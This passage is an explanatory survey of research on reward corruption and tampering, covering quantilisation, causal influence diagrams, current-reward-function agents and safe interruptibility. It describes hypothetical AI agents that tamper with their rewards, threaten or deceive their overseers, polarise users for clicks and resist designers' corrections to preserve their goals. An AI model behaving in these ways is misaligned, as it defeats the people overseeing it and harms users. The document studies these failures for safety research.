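The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback describes. This assumption fits a sensor that fails in certain places, but not a supervisor who misjudges the same situation wherever the agent asks about it.

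Everitt and colleagues used the conditions to compare several ways of teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only if there is no corruption. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them in many places, so they could provide enough reports for a majority vote. The agent can receive careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory.

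Safety researchers disagreed about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent works out a person's goal by watching what they do. Some argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence, while others thought it as vulnerable as any reward maximiser. The paper describes a world with two states in which the person prefers the first but can express a preference only in the second, where the agent misreads their actions. The agent concludes that they prefer the second state and stays there, with the maximum possible regret. Everitt and colleagues add that such a trap has to be much more contrived for CIRL than for ordinary reinforcement learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

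Cross-checking can also work without extra feedback if similar states should have similar rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the intended reward changes gradually from state to state and that corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. Its algorithm marks the states that clash most with the others and replaces their rewards with cautious estimates. In two small grid worlds, an ordinary agent earned an intended reward of 48. An agent with the algorithm earned 64, as much as one that could see the intended reward, but needed roughly twice as many training episodes as that agent.

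### Choosing at random among good options

Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores every state and lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. It then picks one of these at random and stays there, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

Let p be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. In an easy environment, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √p, and the agent's average regret is then at most

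1 − (1 − √p)²

Suppose 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt, so p is 0.1 per cent. The threshold is about 0.97, and roughly 63 states reach it. The agent has about a 3 per cent chance of picking a corrupt state, and otherwise receives at least 0.97 per step. Its average intended reward is therefore at least 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the two Bayesian agents can have a regret close to 1.

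Randomness helps because the states with the highest observed reward are often the corrupt ones, as with the shower and the boat's loop. It would not help if corruption were spread randomly across states. The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of almost 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. An agent that sometimes acts at random will mostly end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the uncorrupted one.

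The guarantee is much weaker if the agent can't stay in one good state. For such environments, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

The same problem exists in language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines systems that generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. This selection favours answers the reward model overrates. The paper's proposed remedy also restrains optimisation, but it lowers the scores of unusual answers instead of choosing at random.

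### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues illustrated these results on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had an intended reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a genuine reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The agents were Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and here acted at random 10 per cent of the time, a "softmax" version that picks better-looking actions more often, and quantilising agents with three different thresholds. Each agent had 100 runs of a million cycles. The average intended rewards at the end were:

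| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, but its observed reward, about 0.92 in every case, made it look successful. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards but usually much higher intended rewards. Their results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there.

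The experiment only partly supports the theory. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same tiles, namely the goals and the corrupt one. A random choice among these should give an average of about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures, but with one goal, the agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 did far worse than random choice, which the definition of the agent does not explain. The regret bound also does not cover this grid, because most of the tiles have low rewards.

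### Three set-ups drawn as causal graphs

In their technical report *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, dated 22 June 2018, Everitt and Hutter asked where a reward process can go wrong. They drew the process as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow shows the influence the designers intend, from the agent's action to the state of the world. Red arrows show unintended influences, such as one from the action directly to the reward.

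Their method is to draw everything the agent could affect, including its own parts, and then question each item in turn. If it is a function, could the designers have specified it wrongly, could something mislead it, or could the agent change it? If it is a signal or a state, could it be misleading, or could the agent interfere with it? They applied the method to three set-ups, with mostly hypothetical examples:

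| Set-up | Source of the reward | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preprogrammed | A function written before the agent starts | A program that maintains a computer system finds the variable holding its reward, and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it |
| Human | A person who gives rewards directly | A robot threatens to break its owner's vinyl records unless it gets full reward |
| Interactive | A reward predictor that keeps learning from human feedback | A program that runs a city submits feedback approving its own actions |

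If a person provides the reward, there is no preprogrammed reward function to get wrong, but the agent can threaten, drug or deceive the person. Everitt and Hutter preferred the interactive set-up, in which human feedback trains a reward predictor, because people can correct the predictor and the agent can use it to judge its plans. However, the feedback is also something new for the agent to tamper with.

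The causal graphs had a practical advantage over the CRMDP because they showed how a state's reward became false, while a CRMDP shows only that it is false. A changed reward signal, a changed reward function and a faked observation are separate arrows in a causal graph, so designers can look for a remedy for each. Later influence diagrams had special kinds of node for the agent's decisions and utility, which these graphs lacked.

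### Simulation optimisation and corruption awareness

One remedy, which Everitt and Hutter call simulation optimisation, changes what the agent maximises. A standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive and adds them up. A simulation optimiser predicts what it will do and observe, and scores that prediction with the reward function it has now. In symbols, with γ as the discount factor:

- standard agent: Σ γᵏ · rₖ
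- simulation optimiser: Σ γᵏ · Rₜ(history up to step k)

The second sum contains neither the future reward signal rₖ nor future reward functions, so changing them can't raise the score directly. The agent can still gain by faking its observations, because the function scores a history that includes them. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, identifies it as the forerunner of the later current-reward-function agents.

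The report uses the term "corruption awareness" for what separates the realistic agents of 2016 from the ignorant ones. Everitt and Hutter now express this difference as two interventions on the same causal graph. The intervention for an aware agent sets the policy at a single step, and later events may replace that policy, whereas the intervention for an unaware agent sets the policy at every step from then on.

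Separating awareness from simulation optimisation shows why awareness alone does not prevent tampering. An aware agent that maximises its reward signal has no reason to protect its reward function, as with the realistic chess agent that alters its chess program. An aware simulation optimiser does protect its reward function but may resist correction, while an unaware one accepts correction more readily. Everitt and Hutter say that many of the ideas in their report had appeared before, but that separating them into distinct tools is new.

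Rohin Shah, reviewing the report in the Alignment Newsletter, objected that such guarantees depend heavily on how the modeller describes the situation. For example, the graph does not determine whether a person who sleeps and wakes up better able to think has had their policy corrupted or is following a fixed policy that takes tiredness into account.

### Who contributed, and from where

In their report's acknowledgements, Everitt and Hutter credit Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, with the first idea of sorting the different kinds of wireheading. They thank Pedro Ortega, a co-author of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for helping with the causal graphs and suggesting that they develop a general method, and Laurent Orseau for many discussions. The credit to Ortega is direct evidence that a DeepMind colleague influenced how they did the research, though they might have turned to causal graphs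 without him.

The long version of the 2017 paper lists Everitt and Hutter at ANU, and Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The shorter version, published at IJCAI, a major AI conference, names only four authors at the top, who ask readers in a footnote to recognise Hutter of ANU as the fourth author. By June 2018, Everitt was listed at both DeepMind and ANU, while Hutter was still listed only at ANU. Because the 2017 paper already had DeepMind co-authors, it isn't clear evidence of what ANU would have produced by itself.

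An earlier draft of the 2018 report won the $5,000 first prize in an alignment research competition that Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) ran with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. One reader questioned the award because the prize was unlikely to have prompted a 67-page paper that was already in progress. Another doubted that decoupled feedback was enough, since an agent can learn what people think of familiar situations and still judge new ones wrongly. The 2017 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming a finite number of states, each of which the agent can learn about.

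## How does a causal influence diagram show what an agent has reason to influence?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph that marks what an agent decides, what it knows when it decides, and the utility it is trying to maximise. The agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if arrows lead from its decision to that variable and on to its utility. Anyone with the diagram can check this without knowing how the agent works inside. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto proved that an agent has no such reason without such a path, provided that it makes a single decision, makes it optimally, and the diagram shows the causal relationships correctly.

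### Building a diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the parts with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The program tries to maximise the person's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the person is, but the program sees only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has three kinds of node:

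- a decision node, for what the agent chooses (calorie intake)
- a utility node, for what it tries to maximise (fitness)
- chance nodes, for everything else (physical activity and step count)

Activity has arrows to the step count and fitness, and calorie intake has an arrow to fitness. If someone changed activity, fitness could change, but changing fitness would not alter past activity. The dotted arrow from step count to calorie intake is an information link, which means the agent knows the step count when it decides.

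A policy gives a probability π(d | pa) for each decision d, where pa is the values of the nodes with arrows into the decision. The program's policy can therefore depend on the step count but not on activity itself. Arrows may not form a loop, so an agent cannot observe the results of a decision before making it.

To turn the graph into a model, one lists the possible values of every node and gives the probability of each value for every combination of values of its direct causes. The model leaves out these probabilities for the decision node, because the policy supplies them. The model and policy together determine the expected total utility, which an optimal policy maximizes. Many models fit the same graph, and the theorems below concern what holds for all of them.

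### Old parts and new ones

Most of these parts are old. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, and their best-known paper on the diagrams dates from 1984. Judea Pearl developed the modern theory of causal graphs. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits them with being the first to combine Pearl's causal models with game theory.

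Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that an ordinary influence diagram requires only the arrows leading onwards from a decision to be causal, whereas Everitt and his co-authors required every arrow to be causal. Suppose an agent's decision fixes some variable X, and X alone fixes the agent's utility. A diagram with arrows from the decision to X and from the decision to utility, but none from X to utility, can still give the right probabilities under every policy, and it meets the older, weaker standard. But it makes X look like a side effect when X is the agent's means of getting utility.

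Earlier researchers mostly used such graphs to find good policies faster, by discarding information that a decision-maker could ignore. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if it became good at its objective.

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call the causal graphs of 2018 a first step towards a unified treatment. They explain that plain causal graphs had to be supplemented with formal theorems about each agent, while a CID contains enough information to infer incentives directly from the graph. Its decision nodes show where the agent's influence starts, and its utility nodes show what the agent is trying to achieve.

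### How information travels through a graph

To find out what an agent would like to know, one has to tell from the graph when one variable can carry information about another. The standard test is d-separation. Two nodes are d-connected if at least one path between them is open, and d-separated if every path is blocked. Whether a path is open depends on which other variables the observer already knows:

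- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes unless the observer knows B.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if the observer knows B or something that B causes.

The rule for colliders is less obvious. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm, and normally neither is evidence about the other. But a homeowner who knows the alarm has gone off, and then hears about an earthquake, has less reason to suspect a burglar.

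Suppose the calorie program also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone. The estimate connects to fitness through the step count and activity, but the program already receives the step count, so this path is blocked and the estimate is useless. The step count connects to fitness through activity, which the program does not observe, so that path is open and the step count is useful. Researchers call the step count a requisite observation and the distance estimate a nonrequisite one. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives a trimmed graph, or "minimal reduction", which two of the tests below use.

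### Four things to ask about a variable

Everitt and colleagues (2021) define four concepts for a diagram with one decision, and prove a test for each:

| Concept | What it asks about a variable X | The graph allows it if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew X before deciding? | X is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
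| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | A directed path leads from X to a utility node in the trimmed graph |
| Response incentive | Does a change in X change the decision under every optimal policy? | A directed path leads from X to the decision in the trimmed graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent's decision change its utility by way of X? | A directed path leads from the decision to X and on to a utility node |

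A directed path follows the arrows forward at every step. The first test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because adding a link to the decision from a variable it affects would create a loop.

The **value of information** of a variable X is the agent's best expected utility with a link from X to the decision, minus its best expected utility without that link. Carey gives the example of a player who gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The player's best expected utility is 0.5 without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so the value of information is 0.5.

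**Value of control** is how much the agent's best expected utility would rise if it also chose how X behaves. For the coin it is again 0.5, because a player who can fix the coin always guesses right. In the calorie example, the gym clothes have value of information but no value of control. Exercise makes them dirty, so seeing them would give the program information about activity, but dirtying them by other means would not make anybody fitter. The tracker firmware does have value of control, although the path from it to fitness runs through the program's own decision. Better firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the program's recommendations.

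There is a **response incentive** on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some outside change to X would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects neither the school nor the grades. An optimal predictor may respond to race, even though race is not an input, because race affects the school. It has no reason to respond to gender, which is an input. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the response incentive on race.

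The grade predictor also shows why value of information and response incentives are separate concepts. Once the predictor knows an applicant's school, also knowing their race would not help it, so race has no value of information. But all optimal predictors could still be unfair, in that the same applicant would have received a different prediction had their race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this way exactly when there is a response incentive on the sensitive attribute. In safety, a response incentive can be desirable, since designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

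**An instrumental control incentive** is the concept that matters most for reward tampering. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation pa, every optimal policy has

E[ U(X_d) | pa ] ≠ E[ U | pa ] for some decision d.

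Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, then the agent gets utility through X. This formalizes the older idea of an instrumental goal.

### What "sound and complete" promises

Each test in the table is sound, meaning that when it rules out an incentive, no model that fits the graph has that incentive. Each is also complete, meaning that when it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model that fits the graph has it. No test based on the graph alone could therefore correctly rule out more incentives.

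In outline, the soundness proof for instrumental control starts from a diagram in which no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d always equals X, or X cannot affect utility, so its value makes no difference. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, whatever the probabilities.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that the graphical criterion is complete by constructing a model in which the agent has an incentive to influence X. The model uses any path from the decision through X to utility. Every node on the path is 0 or 1, and each node after the decision copies the one before it. All nodes off the path are 0. Utility therefore equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. The incentive exists because utility would be 0 if X instead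 took the value it has when the agent chooses 0.

If the path is missing, a designer can rule out the incentive without knowing the probabilities, but finding the path shows only that some set of probabilities would create the incentive, and the real system may have others. For example, the grid-world agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state has no incentive despite the path. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues accepted that the graph can indicate an incentive that the agent doesn't have. They thought such exceptions were probably rare, because a theorem from 1995 shows that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probabilities, but they did not prove the corresponding result for incentives.

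### A recommender that gains from changing its users

*Agent Incentives* applies the tests to a system that picks a series of posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to the user's interests, but they do not want it to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks are easier to get. The diagram has five nodes:

- original user opinions
- a model of those opinions, which the system observes
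- the posts to show (the decision)
- influenced user opinions, after the user has seen the posts
- clicks (the utility)

The posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more appealing, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Only clicks and influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the decision to utility. The graph therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions but not on original opinions. The system would benefit from controlling the original opinions too, but it has no way to affect them.

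Invented click rates can show the incentive at work. Suppose the system chooses between calm and provocative posts, and that provocative posts make opinions more extreme while calm posts leave them alone:

| Chance of a click | Calm posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| User with original opinions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| User with more extreme opinions | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Calm posts have a click rate of 0.5. Provocative posts have a click rate of 0.7 because they change the user's opinions in a way that makes the user more likely to click on them, so the optimal policy is to show provocative posts. To apply the definition, we keep the provocative posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing calm ones. The click rate then drops from 0.7 to 0.4, so part of the system's success comes from changing the user's opinions.

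The designers cannot easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the objective. In the redesigned system, the utility is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still influence opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer have a path to utility, so the system cannot have an instrumental control incentive on them, whatever the probabilities. It still has an incentive on predicted clicks, and therefore a reason to find posts that suit the user. With the invented numbers, it now scores calm posts at 0.5 and provocative ones at 0.4, so it shows the calm ones. The company's real click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

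If the designers train the prediction model on people who have already scrolled through many posts, its predictions will include the effect of changed opinions, and the system will again receive more reward for showing posts that change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw it alone. Carey and colleagues, who published an earlier version of the example, warn more generally that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it, since controlling the proxy may require the same behaviour.

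The redesign also doesn't prevent side effects. If users with their original opinions clicked on provocative posts at a rate of 0.6, the new system would still show those posts and make opinions more extreme. It would have no instrumental control incentive on opinions, because changing them would not help it achieve its objective, but the users would be no better off. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary by Everitt, Carey and colleagues of the work up to 2021, lists this as a limitation to study. Carey's thesis later defined "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether or not the influence is useful to it.

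### How the concepts changed between 2019 and 2021

The first version of the theory, from February 2019, had only two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives, which were other names for value of information and value of control. Carey and colleagues pointed out in January 2020 that these concepts overstated what drives an agent's behaviour. For example, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, so the 2019 definition gave it an intervention incentive on resignation whether or not any of its moves could cause one. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair.

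Their paper added two concepts limited to what an agent can actually do. *Agent Incentives* then combined both papers and settled the names:

| February 2019 | January 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation incentive | | Value of information |
| Intervention incentive | | Value of control |
| | Response incentive | Response incentive |
| | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

The 2019 paper partly acknowledged the problem, stating that an intervention incentive suggests an instrumental goal only if the variable lies downstream of one of the agent's decisions. It avoided the word "control" because that would imply that the agent could influence the variable. The downstream condition was advice on interpreting a result in 2019 and became part of the definition in 2020.

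The new concepts also required a richer model. The 2019 models gave probabilities for each node. In the models used from 2020, each node except the decision is a fixed function of its direct causes and a hidden random factor. Researchers can therefore hold the random factors constant and work out what X would have been after a different decision, which probabilities alone do not determine. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a model of this kind in 2002. The 2020 version is called a structural causal influence model.

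Only part of this work was original. Earlier researchers had developed the concept of value of information, its test and the proof of soundness, and in their 2021 paper Everitt and colleagues claim only the first correct proof of completeness. The concept of value of control was also old, but the full test was new. They claim the definitions, tests and proofs for the other two concepts, though these had a close precedent. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had used influence diagrams to define which outcomes a person intends, but Everitt and colleagues considered that definition insufficiently formal.

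Two other groups of researchers, both including Elias Bareinboim, independently proved the completeness of the value-of-information test in 2020, after the DeepMind preprint had appeared, so that theorem would probably have arrived within a year or two without DeepMind. The instrumental control incentive, the concept best suited to reward tampering, is harder to attribute because it grew out of a collaboration between DeepMind and universities. The 2019 paper came entirely from DeepMind, and its authors included Pedro Ortega, who had helped with the causal graphs of 2018. But the 2020 paper's two lead authors were Ryan Carey, at Oxford, and Eric Langlois, who was at both DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Carey recalls discussing Pearl's causal models and their use for AI safety with Everitt at an Oxford institute in 2019.

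### Comparing safety proposals

In June 2019, Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg used the diagrams to compare proposals for building safe AI. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* covers about a dozen set-ups, from ordinary reinforcement learning to a debate between two systems in which a person picks the winner. Drawing them all the same way showed differences that were hard to see in their original descriptions.

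Reward modelling and CIRL, for instance, both teach an agent what a person wants. In the diagram for reward modelling, the person's feedback has arrows to the agent's rewards, because it trains the function that produces them. In the diagram for CIRL, the person's actions affect the next state of the world and inform the agent, but the rewards come straight from the person's true preferences. The agent never sees those rewards, so even after the task is over it may be unsure how well it did.

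The diagrams also made a known problem with question-answering systems easy to find. If a respected system is rewarded for correct predictions and people read its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, investors may flee and cause the bankruptcy. In the diagram, a path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system can have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" removes this path with a coin toss. People read the answer only if the coin lands heads, in which case the reward is always 0; if it lands tails, the system receives 1 or −1 once the truth is known. The answer therefore can't influence the world when the reward depends on the outcome.

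Armstrong had proposed this in 2017 without the diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues say they were re-deriving known results. The comparison is evidence that the notation is clear and general, but not that it finds new solutions. The formalism has caught on as a shared notation. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to study whether people can get an AI system to report what it knows.

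### When the diagram is wrong

These guarantees apply to the real system only as far as the diagram matches it. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2021 that this problem is smaller for AI than for most uses of causal models, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. That is reasonable for the link between a recommender and its click counter, but less reassuring for reward tampering, where the danger is often a route that the designers did not know about. The 2019 paper mentions a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves made the game Super Mario run arbitrary code. Someone diagramming that game would probably have left out any arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score, and the test would then have wrongly ruled out tampering.

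Modellers also have to choose the nodes. They can represent the state of the world and the reward function as one node or two, and both diagrams can be accurate, but only the diagram with two nodes can show an incentive to change the reward function in particular. A modeller therefore has to suspect a problem before the diagram can show it. A fixed graph is also awkward when one event determines which other causes exist. The 2019 paper recommends decision trees or game trees for those situations, although these are less compact.

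In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own task, uses it to decide what to do, and revises it after seeing the results. People can then inspect the assumptions behind the agent's choices, but the soundness theorem does not guarantee correct conclusions if the model has missed an arrow.

### An ideal agent

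The four concepts describe optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption of optimality by arguing that agents approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. The theory is therefore more useful for warning about what a more capable system would do than for predicting what a present one will do. A weak recommender might never discover that provocative posts increase its reward, and a badly trained one might polarise users by mistake.

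The comparison of safety frameworks defends a related assumption, that it makes sense to treat the system as an agent. A trained program may receive no reward once it is in use, but the paper argues that it often still behaves as if it were maximising the reward from its training, and that the diagram is useful as long as this predicts its behaviour. The paper accepts that the approach reveals little about systems that fail on misleading inputs, or that damage themselves and stop pursuing goals. The approach also fits poorly with large collections of specialised AI services, which may have no common goal.

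Even for an ideal agent, the graph gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot show whether a recommender would gain a great deal or almost nothing from changing opinions. Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive from data is also difficult, because the definition combines two incompatible versions of events, one in which the agent made its actual decision and one in which X behaves as though the agent had made a different decision. Carey notes that statisticians have criticised quantities of this kind because no experiment can measure them without untestable assumptions. The path test avoids this problem because it uses only the graph's arrows.

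### More than one decision

The theorems from 2019 to 2021 cover only diagrams with a single decision, but most agents act repeatedly. One workaround is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. This works for an agent alone in an MDP, but the diagram then no longer shows which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. Another is to hold every decision but one fixed, which can give the wrong answer if the other decisions would adapt.

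Everitt, Fox and colleagues give an example from ordinary reinforcement learning, where many systems consist of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends on the action and not on what the action later does to the world. The single-decision test therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. But training adjusts the critic until its scores predict the real reward, so the actor chooses actions as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward. The test is sound for the actor's diagram, but it misses this behaviour of the whole system.

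Carey reports that in 2022 Chris van Merwijk and colleagues extended part of the theory by proving a complete test for value of information for a single agent with several decisions, as long as the agent never forgets anything still useful to it. For agents that do forget useful things, Carey's thesis proved that some observations that existing tests cannot rule out can matter, but there was still no complete test in 2024.

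## How can judging the future by the current reward function remove the motive to tamper?

An agent that scores every predicted future with its current reward function gains nothing by swapping that function for one that is easier to satisfy, because the replacement would not be used for scoring. Designers can build such an agent by changing one index in its objective. They must then choose whether its planning should account for how a changed reward function would change its later behaviour. An agent that accounts for this will protect its reward function, even from its designers, while one that does not has no incentive to resist their corrections. Everitt and his co-authors described both designs in their reward-tampering paper, posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021.

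### Two routes to reward

The paper starts from an MDP whose reward function can change. The function's settings at step t, Θₜ, and the intended settings, Θ*, become nodes in the diagram. The next settings follow the distribution

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ)

The formula covers interference by the agent, whose action Aₜ can alter the settings, and correction by the user, who moves them towards Θ*. It does not separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, so the designers also have to list the combinations of state and action they consider acceptable. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, that list excludes both stepping on a settings tile and walking around the user to avoid a correction.

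The agent's first action, A₁, can reach its later rewards by two kinds of path:

- through the world: A₁ → S₂ → R₂, or A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃
- through the reward function: A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, or A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃

The agent can get reward along the first kind of path by moving rocks and diamonds, or along the second by changing how much reward they give. The user wants only the first, but a standard agent adds up rewards regardless of how they came about. Everitt and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that most algorithms that learn from a reward at each step have this incentive to tamper. If what the agent has learned lets it predict the effect of tampering, it can discover that tampering increases its reward.

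### Changing one index

Suppose the agent is at step k and the last step is m. The two objectives are:

- standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- current-reward-function agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run from t = k + 1 to m. The standard agent scores each future state with the settings that will be in force at that time, while the current-reward-function agent scores them all with the current settings, Θₖ. Future settings therefore no longer have arrows to the reward the agent maximises, so changing them does not directly affect that reward.

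The agent could still get more reward if Θₖ were different, for example if it gave every outcome the maximum reward. But Θₖ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so there is no path from the action to Θₖ. In influence diagram terms, Θₖ has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

To use this objective, an agent must be able to predict future states and have "query access" to its reward function, meaning that it can submit an imagined state and get back a score. Everitt and Hutter described the difference in 2018: a standard agent predicts the evaluations it will receive, while this one predicts future states and evaluates them itself. They also proved that a standard agent treats any run with full reward at every step as optimal, even if the reward was corrupted. The other agent treats such a run as optimal only if its current reward function also rates it as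 optimal.

Query access is easy to provide when the reward function is a program or a trained model. It is harder when a person hands out rewards directly, because there is no function to query. Everitt and Hutter warned that an agent may not be able to reconstruct the function from the rewards, since the rewards may be false and very different accounts of what the person wants can fit them.

The name "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, was in use by June 2019. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes an agent that uses its "current or initial" reward function. If a user corrects the reward function, an agent that uses the initial one would never adopt the correction, while an agent that uses the current one adopts it at the next step.

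### Why the agent may undo its own work

Because k moves forward with time, the agent may pursue a different objective at each step. Everitt and his co-authors give the example of an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area, receives a correction, and then has to remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. They call this behaviour time-inconsistent, a term they take from a 2014 paper by Tor Lattimore and Hutter.

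An example with invented numbers shows how much reward is lost when the reward function starts out wrong. Suppose two rocks sit in the goal area for five steps before the user corrects the function, and for another five while the agent removes them. One diamond then sits there for 20 steps. The observed reward is 2 per step before the correction, −2 during the removal and 1 afterwards, for a total of 10 − 10 + 20 = 20. The intended reward is −2 per step for the first ten steps and 1 per step after that, for a total of 0. If the function had been right from the start and the diamond had been in place for all 30 steps, both totals would have been 30.

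The new objective does not prevent this, because it specifies how to score a future state but not how to predict it. Future states depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on its settings at the time. A TI-considering agent predicts that each later action will serve whatever settings are then in force, while a TI-ignoring agent predicts that all its later actions will serve the present settings, Θₖ.

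### The agent that protects its reward function

A TI-considering agent is in effect a series of agents, one per step, each with its own reward function. Everitt and his co-authors therefore draw it as a diagram with several decision-makers. The direct route from Θ₂ to the first agent's reward has gone, but a longer one remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The first agent's action affects the second agent's settings, which determine how the second agent acts on the world. The first agent scores the result with Θ₁, so it has a reason to make sure its successor pursues the same goals.

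The agent plans this way by working backwards. It first calculates the best final action for every combination of state and settings, then the best action one step earlier, given what will follow, and so on back to the present. It has to predict changes in its reward function as well as changes in the world.

Everitt and his co-authors conclude that, under three assumptions discussed below, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Here, preserving it means ensuring that the successor's best policies are among those that are best by the agent's own reward function, so doubling every reward would do no harm. This is Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals.

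Such protection is useful when the function is right. Everitt and Hutter point out that such an agent would guard its reward function against hackers and avoid damaging it while improving its software. They consider damage to the goal worse than most other accidents. An agent that breaks its sensors usually leaves the world much as it would have been without the agent, but one with a corrupted goal may work effectively against the original goal.

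The agent will also avoid correction by its designers or users if it can, because correcting a mistake likewise gives the agent's successor different settings.

### The agent that does not plan for changes

The TI-ignoring design uses an idea from research on how to switch off a learning agent safely. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person has in effect changed the robot's task while only trying to keep it dry.

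They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. The agent should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To let it keep exploring, the designers at first carry out only some of the requested interruptions, then raise the proportion towards 100 per cent over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best without them.

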